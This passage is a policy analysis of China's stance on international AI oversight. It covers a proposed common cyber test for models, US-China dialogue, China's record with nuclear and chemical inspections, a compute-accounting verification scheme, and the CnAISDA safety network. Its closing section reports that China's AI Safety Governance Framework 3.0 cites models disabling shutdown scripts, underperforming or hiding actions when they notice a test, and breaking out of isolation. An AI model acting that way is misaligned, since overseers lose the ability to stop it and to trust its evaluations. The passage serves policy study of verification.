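The timing was awkward because on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. China's commerce ministry also announced the September exchange on AI, which took place within the trade talks. Officials who discuss runaway AI agents through a trade mechanism will find it hard to avoid discussing chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had recommended in May that the two governments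 discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

### A common test for cyber risk

In July 2026, China proposed a common cybersecurity test for large AI models in a position paper submitted to the first meeting of a new UN forum on information security. Of China's official proposals, this is the closest to a technical job for an agency. The forum is permanent and open to every UN member, and it decides by consensus.

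China wants a standard and a "system" for testing AI. Global Times reports that the stated aim is to make AI a shield for cybersecurity and keep it from becoming a tool of hegemony. China also wants states not to damage one another's critical infrastructure by cyber means. The testing proposal goes further than the 2023 Initiative, which called for testing by risk level but did not propose a worldwide standard.

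A testing system is much harder to agree on than a testing standard. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a hundred practice networks. Its score will depend on how long it has, which software tools it can use, and whether the developer has switched off its refusals to help with attacks, so one laboratory could correctly report 30 break-ins and another 60. A standard would set those conditions, but a system would also need somebody to run the tests, some assurance that the developer had handed over its real model, and a rule about what happens when a model scores too high.

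Global Times' account of the paper names no body to run the tests, and the forum itself consists of diplomats with no laboratory. There are at least three candidates:

- National institutes could each test their own country's models and accept one another's results. This fits the "mutual recognition platforms" in China's 2025 Action Plan and seems the likeliest reading, but foreigners would then have to trust Chinese testers.
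- A UN body such as the International Telecommunication Union could do it. That would fit the official preference for the UN, but the body would need staff who understand frontier models and permission to examine them.
- WAICO could do it from Shanghai. Washington would be unlikely to send American models to a Chinese-led organisation that it has not joined.

Foreign testers can already examine many Chinese models without Beijing's permission, because the companies publish the weights. Most leading American models are closed, so testing one thoroughly requires the developer's help. A universal testing standard might therefore require American companies to provide more additional access than Chinese ones, at least for models already released. This would not apply to testing before release, when Chinese companies also keep their weights secret.

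China also has a commercial reason to want a common test. Bessent said in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and a good score on a test that other governments accepted would help Chinese companies answer that charge. A developer that wants a certificate has a reason to let somebody examine its product, an incentive that most schemes for inspecting AI lack, so the commercial motive does not discredit the proposal.

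### The case for starting with two countries

Some Chinese scholars think an international system would have to start with an understanding between Beijing and Washington. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who regards American policy as containment, still wants the two countries to agree on security red lines, alongside an international mechanism within the UN framework. Her colleague Xue Lan has suggested joint safety standards and emergency protocols. Sun Chenghao proposes that the two countries exchange experience in managing AI's social effects, such as youth unemployment.

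Their proposals rest on similar reasoning. An agreement between the two leading AI powers would cover most of the problem, and two delegations can settle a technical question faster than 193 can. Neither power will open its laboratories to a country it suspects of wanting to cripple it, but smaller steps, such as comparing test methods or reporting an accident, do little harm if the other side behaves badly. They also let each government learn whether the other keeps its word.

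Camp and Bachman take a similar position from the American side. In April 2025 they recommended an official dialogue on military AI, a summit with AI on the agenda, and more unofficial meetings that include engineers and scientists. Summits have since taken place. They also suggested that Washington turn to Britain and Japan if cooperation with China proved impossible.

There is limited evidence so far that trust accumulates. The meetings at Bletchley, Geneva and Lima produced no means of verification, and talks between the Chinese and American governments largely stopped for more than a year after a change of American president. China has also suspended talks with Washington because of disputes over Taiwan. A bilateral channel might even make an agency less likely if it reassured both governments enough that they no longer saw a need for one.

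Trust probably does not have to come first, either. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites because they did not trust each other. They could do so because both wanted the missiles gone and knew what inspectors should look for. The Chinese and American governments have no such agreement on what to look for in AI, and bilateral talks could help most with this. If Chinese and American institutes ran the same cyber test on the same published model and compared their scores, they would learn something any future inspector would need, without revealing secrets.

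### Does the dialogue contradict the UN-first position?

Chinese diplomats have for years criticised small groups that make rules for everyone, and a two-country dialogue could face the same objection. A reporter raised this at the foreign ministry on 28 September 2026, suggesting that the dialogue was closer to the American model of governance. The reporter asked whether China's position had shifted and whether such a mechanism could be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide.

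Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China "consistently maintains" that the UN should be the main channel. He said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, and called the dialogue an important way to advance AI for good and a part of stable relations between the two countries. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports no direct answer to the second question.

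Guo's answer is consistent so far, since the dialogue has made no rules that bind anyone else. The dialogue is also the only kind of cooperation Washington is offering, so if Beijing refused to talk outside the UN, it would not be talking to the United States about AI safety at all. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump again rejected global rules for AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work out sensible rules together, according to United Daily News.

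China has made similar arrangements with American allies. In November, China and Australia agreed to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, United Daily News reports. Sada El-Balad describes a joint statement in which the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers supported a UN role in governing military AI. China used its meeting with the Dutch to gather support for its UN position, so bilateral talks and UN diplomacy can reinforce each other.

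The contradiction would become real if Beijing and Washington agreed on a threshold or a test and then expected everyone else to adopt it. The NPT began similarly. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva, leaving the article on inspection blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty the following year. Developing countries could object to a testing standard that China and the United States had settled before anyone else saw it, much as Beijing once objected to the NPT.

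## China's record with nuclear inspectors and arms-control verification

No international body is publicly known to have inspected a Chinese AI laboratory. The best guide to whether Beijing would allow it is its mixed record with inspections and arms control in older fields. By its own count, China had received 701 chemical weapons inspections by the end of 2024, most of them at civilian factories. But its agreement with the IAEA lets it remove a nuclear plant from the inspectors' list whenever it chooses, and it refuses to join the United States and Russia in talks on cutting nuclear arsenals.

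### Nuclear inspectors by invitation

China joined the IAEA in 1984, after years of attacking the nuclear treaties of the 1960s as a superpower monopoly. At the agency's annual conference the next year, the Chinese delegate Zhou Ping said China would voluntarily place some civilian installations under safeguards "at an appropriate time". The offer surprised the other delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*, and Zhou did not say which installations it covered. China had a practical reason to reassure suppliers, since it wanted foreign reactors and had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States two months earlier.

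China and the IAEA signed their safeguards agreement in September 1988, and it took effect a year later. China joined the NPT only in March 1992, so it let inspectors in before it accepted the treaty that obliges most other countries to do so.

China says in its April 2026 report to NPT members, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), that it has submitted 30 facilities for safeguards. They include power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line. China decides which facilities to offer, and the IAEA selects from among them. The IAEA's conclusion for 2024 on the five nuclear-weapon states covered only material in the facilities it had selected. Searches found no IAEA figure for how many of China's 30 it has selected or how often inspectors visit them.

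Nuclear-weapon states normally have few facilities under safeguards. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) listed two in the United States and none in Russia. Since all five states may legally own nuclear weapons, inspectors gain little by checking that a particular reactor isn't helping to make one. The IAEA tends to choose plants where it can learn something, such as China's high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, for which it and China developed a new inspection method.

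### What the inspectors may not see

At a plant the IAEA has selected, its inspectors have real powers. China must keep accounts of the nuclear material and report changes to the agency, normally within 30 days of the end of the month. Inspectors read the accounts, take their own measurements and calculate a balance:

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − measured closing stock

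A plant that starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg should have 1,020 kg left. If inspectors measure 1,017 kg, they have to find out whether measurement error explains the missing 3 kg. They can ask for a special inspection if China's explanation does not satisfy them. If the IAEA's Board of Governors concludes that the agency cannot verify the material, the Board can report China to the Security Council, where China has a veto.

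The text of the agreement, IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), also gives China several ways to limit or escape inspection:

- It can remove a facility from the list, with advance notice except in exceptional circumstances.
- It can withdraw nuclear material from a selected plant, and safeguards on that material then end.
- It must approve each inspector, although repeated refusals that obstruct inspections go to the Board.
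- It can insist that inspectors study its most sensitive design information in China and leave the documents there.
- After consulting the agency, it can end the whole agreement with six months' notice if it thinks the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

Military sites are outside the agreement altogether.

In 2002, China became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Uribe and colleagues found that China's version leaves out every article on short-notice visits and environmental sampling. It also limits China's reports to activities that involve countries without nuclear weapons. If such a country says it bought nuclear equipment from China, the IAEA can check that against China's report, but it learns almost nothing about China's own programme.

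Russia's protocol is about as limited as China's. Britain and France allow short-notice visits with restrictions. The United States adopted the full text but may exclude any place or activity of direct national security significance without giving a reason. Uribe and her colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe the American terms generously. Still, none of the five countries gave inspectors unrestricted access.

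China wants other countries to accept more nuclear inspection than it accepts itself. In *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported making comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol universal. The NPT permits this double standard, but an AI agency with the "equal rules" that Beijing wants would not allow one.

China has been more open about nuclear safety. In July 2025 an IAEA team finished a 12-day review of how China regulates nuclear safety, covering all facilities and activities. The team praised China's progress and suggested improvements in areas such as inspection and emergency preparedness. Countries that do badly in an IAEA safety review face no penalty, so a similar review of AI regulation would be a milder form of the international audit that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024.

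### Chemical factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with China as an original member. Unlike the NPT, which gives nuclear-weapon states a privileged status, it has no privileged class of members. Every member must declare certain chemical plants, whoever owns them, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by the State Council Information Office in November 2025, reports a total of 701 inspections, which is about 25 a year. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial facilities. The paper does not break down the other 193, but they probably include visits to sites where Japan abandoned chemical weapons in the Second World War. China welcomes those visits and wants the OPCW to supervise Japan's clean-up more strictly.

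China says it has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is partly because its chemical industry is large and the convention requires members to accept routine inspections. Still, foreign inspectors have been visiting Chinese factories with trade secrets to protect for more than 25 years. These visits resemble inspections of an AI company more closely than visits to a state-run reactor do.

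China had good reasons to accept inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It says it has no chemical weapons of its own, so honest inspections should not expose a military secret. Countries outside the convention face limits on trade in some chemicals, and China had a growing chemical industry to protect. Belfield's proposed chip treaty would use a similar incentive.

Under the convention's toughest measure, the challenge inspection, a member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member has ever requested one, so China's good record comes from routine inspections. But in 2018 China voted against giving the OPCW the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and in the white paper it opposes investigations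 that bypass the convention's own procedures.

### Who can demand a test-ban inspection

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. The treaty cannot take effect until both countries and several others ratify it, and nobody can carry out an on-site inspection under it until then.

In the Geneva negotiations, China argued hard over how an inspection should start. It wanted the evidence to come from the treaty's own network of sensors and objected to requests based on intelligence gathered by individual states. The United States had far better satellites and spies, so a rule allowing national intelligence would have favored it in practice, even though the rule applied equally to every state. China also wanted inspections to require approval by two-thirds of the treaty's Executive Council, while the United States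 wanted them to be easier to start.

The final text requires 30 of 51 votes. States may submit their own intelligence if they obtained it in line with international law. Beijing had recent reason for caution because in 1993 American officials had accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and a search in a Saudi port found none.

The same argument would probably arise over AI. The United States could use satellite images and information from chip suppliers to accuse China of hiding a data centre. China would probably insist that an agency collect its own evidence and that a large majority approve any surprise inspection.

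China has helped build the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory, and all are complete except an infrasound station in Beijing, which will detect very low-frequency sound from explosions. Progress was slow, and the first certification came in December 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty. The treaty's organisation has now certified six of the stations, the latest in Kunming in August 2025. China also says it has been the second-largest financial contributor since 2020.

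### Plutonium reports and arsenal talks

Plutonium from civilian reactors can be used in bombs. In 1997 nine countries, including China, agreed to send the IAEA yearly figures for their civilian plutonium stocks. The reports are voluntary and involve no inspections, so they are one of the easiest forms of nuclear openness. The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning Its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2016) is one of China's later reports.

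As of 2 March 2026, China had not submitted its civilian plutonium reports for 2017 to 2024 to the IAEA, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). In its last report, China declared 40.9 kg of separated plutonium at the end of 2016. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so that was enough for about five. Russia reported 66.1 tonnes for 2024, about 1,600 times as much.

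China's plans for producing plutonium, rather than the size of its existing stock, may have made reporting more sensitive. It has been building fast reactors, which can produce more plutonium, and plants to separate plutonium from used fuel. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor puts China's military plutonium at only 2.9 tonnes, so even a few hundred kilograms from civilian plants could support a noticeably larger arsenal. China may simply want to keep others uncertain. The missing reports don't prove that it has moved civilian plutonium into weapons.

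China is much more open about why it refuses three-way talks with the United States and Russia. In its 2026 NPT report, it calls the demand that it join "not fair, reasonable, or realistic", because its arsenal is far smaller than theirs. It wants the two to make deep, verifiable cuts first. In July 2020 Fu Cong, who then headed the foreign ministry's arms-control department and is now ambassador to the UN, said China would happily join the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. China also suspended two-way talks with the United States in July 2024 in a dispute over Taiwan.

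The refusal makes military sense. A country with a small arsenal relies partly on secrecy about the number and location of its missiles, because an accurate list would help an enemy destroy them in a first strike. So China prefers to be open about its intentions rather than its arsenal. The white paper calls China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first "the most practical measure of transparency", and the 2026 report says states should become more transparent voluntarily and gradually.

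When China shows foreigners a nuclear weapons site, it may be one that no longer matters. In March 2026, it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a disused facility in Chongqing that was 85% complete when construction stopped.

### Does equality or weakness explain the pattern?

China may refuse intrusive inspection when inspection would expose a weaker force, and accept it when the rules are equal. The cases support the first claim better than the second.

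| Case | Equal rules? | What checks could expose | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical factories | Yes | Trade secrets | Accepts routine inspection |
| Civilian nuclear plants | No; China sets much of its own terms | Little, since China picks the plants | Accepts, without short-notice visits |
| Nuclear tests | Yes, once the treaty takes effect | Weapons work at a test site | Signed but not ratified; hosts sensors |
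| Civilian plutonium | Yes, for all nine countries | Material that could enlarge a small arsenal | Stopped reporting |
| Nuclear arsenals | No terms agreed | The size and location of a smaller force | Refuses three-way talks |

Equal rules were not enough to keep China reporting its plutonium or to get it to ratify the test ban. Fear of exposure explains more of China's record, but it doesn't fully explain the narrow Additional Protocol, since inspectors could visit civilian reactors without learning where missiles are. China may have kept the protocol narrow simply because no treaty required nuclear-weapon states to accept such visits and it had little to gain by volunteering.

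The benefits of joining seem to matter to China as much as equal treatment under the rules. Accepting chemical inspections protected its trade, and accepting nuclear safeguards helped it buy foreign technology and join an organisation that the other major powers already belonged to. China would have gained nothing comparable by continuing its plutonium reports or counting its missiles with American officials present. Equal treatment alone might not be enough to bring China into an AI agency.

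China also supports strong verification where it has not had to accept it. It wants an "internationally and effectively verifiable" ban on making nuclear material for weapons, but insists on negotiating it in a Geneva conference where any member can block progress. The white paper supports a binding protocol on biological weapons with an effective verification mechanism, and a "dedicated global biological arms control and biosecurity agency". The United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001, so Beijing has been able to ask for one without facing inspections.

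The biological weapons position still matters for AI because biotechnology, like AI, is a civilian industry with military uses, and its dangerous products can be hard to detect. Beijing evidently does not object in principle to a global agency or binding verification for such a field. Yet in the same white paper's section on military AI, it asks only for an inclusive "international mechanism" and a framework based on broad consensus.

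China's position on space is similar to its position on military AI. In 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space, which they revised in 2014, but the draft left verification to a possible later agreement. China also says that verification for nuclear disarmament should not develop separately from specific treaties, and it opposes a single template for all of them. If China took the same view of AI, it would want to agree on limits for AI before discussing a general inspectorate.

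### Autonomous weapons and the military AI summits

Searches found no instance of China accepting outside verification of military AI. In 2018, at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition was very narrow, covering only weapons that, among other criteria, could not be stopped once started and could learn and expand their abilities beyond human expectations. Few militaries would want such weapons, so China could support the ban without giving up much.

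Even a broader ban would be hard to check. A software update could allow a drone that had needed a person to approve each target to choose its own, so inspectors could not tell from examining it what it could do later.

China endorsed the call to action at the first international summit on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document at the Seoul summit in 2024 or the declaration at the summit in Spain in February 2026. The United States did not endorse the 2026 declaration either. These texts were voluntary and did not provide for inspections, so China's refusals do not show how it would respond to verification.

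The white paper says people must keep control of weapons systems and take ultimate responsibility for them. It also calls for quality control, plans for responding to risks, and steps to prevent proliferation. The Chinese military could do all of this without allowing anyone else to check.

### One data centre under three sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese company runs a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. A treaty requires it to declare any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Belfield described in 2024 as an emerging standard. In 30 days, the whole centre could do:

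100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

A secret run would therefore take up nearly all of the centre for a month, and inspectors could look for it by accounting for chip hours much as they account for uranium. The chips have 72 million hours available that month. If inspectors can account for 70 million from records, the other 2 million are enough for only about 3% of a run at the threshold. Small errors would not matter much unless the company combined unexplained hours from many months or sites.

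Belfield suggests checking the records by having an auditor send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. If 1% of the chips were secretly in use, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Inspectors could also visit to check the chips for tampering.

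How much this would tell them about China as a whole depends on the inspection rules.

| Model | What an inspector could check | What China could still hide | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary offer | Chips and usage records at a centre China has listed | Every unlisted centre | The centre's size and workload |
| Comprehensive safeguards with a full Additional Protocol | All declared chips and large centres; short-notice visits to look for undeclared work | Military work, if the treaty excludes it | National computing power, chip supply and research plans |
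| Chemical weapons | Whether declared centres are doing forbidden work; any suspected site after a challenge | Details shielded during the visit | Model abilities, training methods and possibly military projects |

Under a voluntary offer, inspectors might find a data centre's records completely accurate and still miss a dangerous training run, because China could conduct the run at a centre it had never listed, or take the inspected centre off the list before the run began. The visits would mainly help both sides test inspection methods, much as the IAEA uses the gas-cooled reactor.

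The comprehensive model would close that gap, but comprehensive nuclear safeguards cover only peaceful activities. Military AI is legal, so negotiators would have to decide whether to include military data centres. Leaving them out would let a government move the secret run to an army base, while including them would show inspectors how much computing power the armed forces had.

The inventory could also reveal American chips that Washington does not allow China to buy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A list of serial numbers could help American investigators find the sellers. China's nuclear agreement forbids the IAEA from sharing what it learns with other governments, and an AI agency would need an equally strict rule, which Washington might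 not like.

Inspections modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would focus on what a data centre was doing. Inspectors would arrive with a few days' notice and compare the company's declaration with its equipment and records. But during a challenge inspection, the convention lets a state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant could still examine the tanks and pipes, but those at a data centre would have little to examine except the server cabinets.

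A better idea to borrow from the chemical weapons rules would be tests that reveal only what inspectors need to know. During a challenge inspection, a state can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains banned or related substances, which keeps the rest of its composition secret. Similarly, a program that both sides had examined could read the company's logs and report only whether any run had crossed the threshold, keeping model weights and customers' names private. Someone would still have to check that the logs were complete and that nobody had altered the program.

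China seems most likely to accept routine checks of this kind, because every country would follow the same rules and inspectors would see little beyond the result of the check. It would find challenge inspections much harder to accept, but without them a secret military centre might go undetected.

### China as one of two leaders

China made most of these choices when it was poorer, and it often joined systems that others had designed. China would help write the rules for AI. It could use that position to insist on equal inspections, or to obtain the same freedom to choose which sites to open to inspectors that it has under its nuclear agreement, and Washington might want that freedom too.

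China is also behind in computing power. Gomes cites 2025 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance and China about 15%, or one fifth of the American share. By outside estimates, China had about 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025, roughly one sixth of the American stockpile. If relative weakness decides whether Beijing accepts inspectors, it may see its position in AI as similar to its position in nuclear weapons.

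Data centres do not need to be hidden the way missiles do. The largest are already visible in satellite images, and Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to test. China would have more reason to hide its supply of banned chips, its military projects and its unreleased models. An agency could leave some of these out of its inspections, but it could hardly ignore an unreleased model that might be dangerous.

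Much of the evidence about China's record comes from its own government, and five cases are too few to establish a rule. They also don't show how China would respond if the United States offered to open its best laboratories on the same terms, as it would under an AI agency, because Washington has never made such an offer.

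## Who shapes the policy in Beijing and where they differ on binding oversight

The Chinese foreign ministry could negotiate an AI agency, but it could not open a data centre to foreign inspectors on its own authority. Inspections would affect the internet regulator, the economic ministries, the security services and the military, so the decision would almost certainly go to the Communist Party's top leaders. We found no public document that shows how these bodies would divide over an IAEA-style agency. The table's third column lists their public positions, and the last column lists inferences from those positions and the bodies' tasks.

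| Body | Task | Documented position | Likely view of foreign inspectors (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Sets national priorities | Fast AI development, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Would decide, and would weigh safety against growth and secrecy |
| Foreign ministry | Negotiates abroad | The UN as main channel; decisions by consensus | Open to talks, wary of duties that others do not share |
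| Cyberspace Administration | Regulates online content and AI services | Company self-assessment, outside testing and official spot checks | Would want to keep the checks in its own hands |
| Industry ministry | Promotes industry; oversees several research institutes | Guides voluntary safety commitments by companies | Protective of companies, though its institutes could supply testers |
| Planning commission | Steers the economy | Joint author of the 2026 policy on AI agents | Against anything that slows investment |
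| Science ministry | Funds and guides research | Ethical norms of 2021: AI always under human control | Open to scientific exchange |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and counter-intelligence | Foreign AI threatens political security and infrastructure | Opposed, because inspectors could be spies |
| Military | Defence | People must keep control of weapons | Opposed to any access to its own computing |
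| Companies | Build and sell AI | Voluntary safety commitments | Afraid of leaks, but interested in a certificate that helps exports |
| Academic advisers | Advise officials; meet foreign experts | Some have signed calls for international verification | The most favourable group |

### Leaders, regulators and companies

The Party's leaders want both rapid development and more control. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting to set economic and social policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". In April 2025 the Politburo held its second group study session on AI. Singer and colleagues quote the official summary, which warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, who wanted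 AI to spread quickly through the economy, within weeks of the company's success in January 2025. No safety scientist is known to have had comparable access that year.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in 2025, does much of the day-to-day regulation. It is also the office of a Party commission, so it carries more political weight than its government title suggests. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published in Hong Kong by The Standard. The three bodies can therefore agree on duties for Chinese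 companies, but agreeing to let foreigners check those companies is much harder.

The Ministry of State Security has different worries. Its minister, Chen Yixin, put regime security first in his September 2026 list of AI risks, according to Vesti.bg. He feared that hostile forces could use models outside Chinese control to spread messages that threaten "political security". Reuters reports that he also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. At about the same time, a small team of programmers in California announced that they had used AI to write a computer worm that could expose millions of WeChat accounts if released, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Such episodes give the security services a reason to want international limits on American models and to keep American inspectors out of Chinese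 computer systems.

Companies also have influence, though there is little public evidence of how they use it. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. Singer and colleagues see these as a Chinese version of the commitments Zhipu had signed in Seoul. Companies also help write official guidance, so they can object to a requirement long before it becomes public.

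### How CnAISDA came about

The best-documented case of experts influencing Chinese policy on AI safety is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and his colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

A few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. Their opportunity came in November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced government institutes to study and test advanced models. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists, prompted by Max Tegmark, a prominent US-based AI researcher, welcomed the idea of a Chinese equivalent. The Third Plenum adopted its safety goal the next month. The decision did not specify which risks it meant, but some people took it as a sign that the leadership might consider frontier AI safety a priority.

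Several groups then competed to become China's safety institute. New organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites purportedly representing such an institute. Zeng Yi, the scientist who had briefed the Security Council, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led an institute for the city of Beijing. In September he showed a slide at the UN that mentioned a national research network. There was no official announcement for months.

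CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, after other countries' institutes had formed an international network without China. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, presents the new body as China's bid to join that network.

CnAISDA's best-known figures are Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng. The website does not list Fu, but she introduced the organisation in Paris and wrote about it in the South China Morning Post. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, where Yao, Xue and Fu all work. Tsinghua is a suitable host because it has many foreign contacts and trains much of China's technical elite. As at other Chinese universities, its leaders are generally Party officials, so its international work is unlikely to differ much from government policy.

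### Why it is a network

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it has its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

One explanation for CnAISDA's network structure is that it spared the government from choosing a winner among the rival groups. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* offers a harsher one. It calls CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat, and says this form suggests that Chinese research institutions have no unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had not settled on an approach. The two explanations are compatible, since a network lets an undecided government avoid offending institutions that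 want the same job and commits it to little. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes from existing organisations, so the structure alone does not prove that Beijing was unserious.

CnAISDA's lack of a testing role is more significant, because some of its members already have the expertise. Three of them evaluate models, and some of their tests cover catastrophic risks, such as whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, although Singer and colleagues say the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. A national testing agency would have needed access to companies' unreleased models and some authority over their release. That might have put it in conflict with the CAC and with companies that the leadership was encouraging, though no source documents such a conflict.

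The government's role in CnAISDA is unclear. Fu said only that it was set up "with government support". Singer and colleagues suggest that the planning commission may have sponsored it, because the commission had recently become more active in AI governance, but they could not confirm this. CnAISDA can speak for China at conferences, but because its sponsor is unknown, Beijing can still disown what it says.

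The organisation's name and founding document also differ between languages. The English name puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese name reverses the order. The English document calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese calls for early warning without mentioning thresholds. The English also refers to curbing the "proliferation" of dangerous models, while the Chinese uses an ordinary word for distribution. Translation may explain these differences, but the English would give a foreign reader a slightly stronger impression of limits, in language closer to that of nuclear arms control.

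### How much influence the experts gained

The launch of CnAISDA shows that a small group of experts can persuade the Chinese government to support a new organisation for discussing catastrophic risk, but not that they can persuade it to restrict Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues call the launch a significant victory for the experts, but think officials supported it mainly because they wanted to take part in global discussions. The experts offered the government a way into meetings it might otherwise have missed, and the government had to give up almost nothing in return.

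The Politburo's warning two months after the launch is the best evidence of wider influence. Its language was close to the experts' own, though officials could have reached the same view by reading about American models. Singer and colleagues proposed the Shanghai AI conference of July 2025 as an early test of whether concrete commitments would follow. The result was mixed, since the Action Plan included a safety section but WAICO's published aims omit verification. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the conference, describes CnAISDA as still facing obstacles to turning its ambition into influence.

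CnAISDA organised a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, covering evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Searches found no later activity, and no reports that the association has since gained a laboratory or the power to examine models.

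WAICO may reduce CnAISDA's importance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the new intergovernmental body will replace CnAISDA as China's main channel for AI safety work abroad. The July meeting shows that this had not happened two days after WAICO's founding agreement was signed. The two could coexist, since WAICO's members are governments and CnAISDA's are research institutions. But if WAICO took over, safety-minded experts would lose a platform of their own, and AI safety would pass to diplomats who care more about access to technology.

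### Three versions of the safety framework

The experts' concerns have had a clearer effect on official guidance. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The CAC guides the work, and its data and technology centre helps draft the text, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). According to a commentary on the South Korean site OhmyNews, 26 research institutes, universities and companies were among the drafters of the latest version. Geopolitechs argues that the annual updates let the CAC keep its influence over AI without new binding law.

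TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was meant to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice and dealt mainly with flaws in the technology and dangers in its use. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the second version, from September 2025, refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them. The second version also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that it showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

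TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more specific about how control might fail. Besides warning about self-improving AI, the drafters cite industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

- Models refused to stop when told to, and changed or disabled the script that would have shut them down.
- Models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
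- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and entered real systems outside.

The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust a safety test. Chinese official guidance now accepts that a model may mislead its examiners, which matters for any future inspectorate. The drafters also want research into commonly agreed rules for catastrophic risks. They do not say who should agree on the rules, though elsewhere they recommend working through WAICO and similar bodies.

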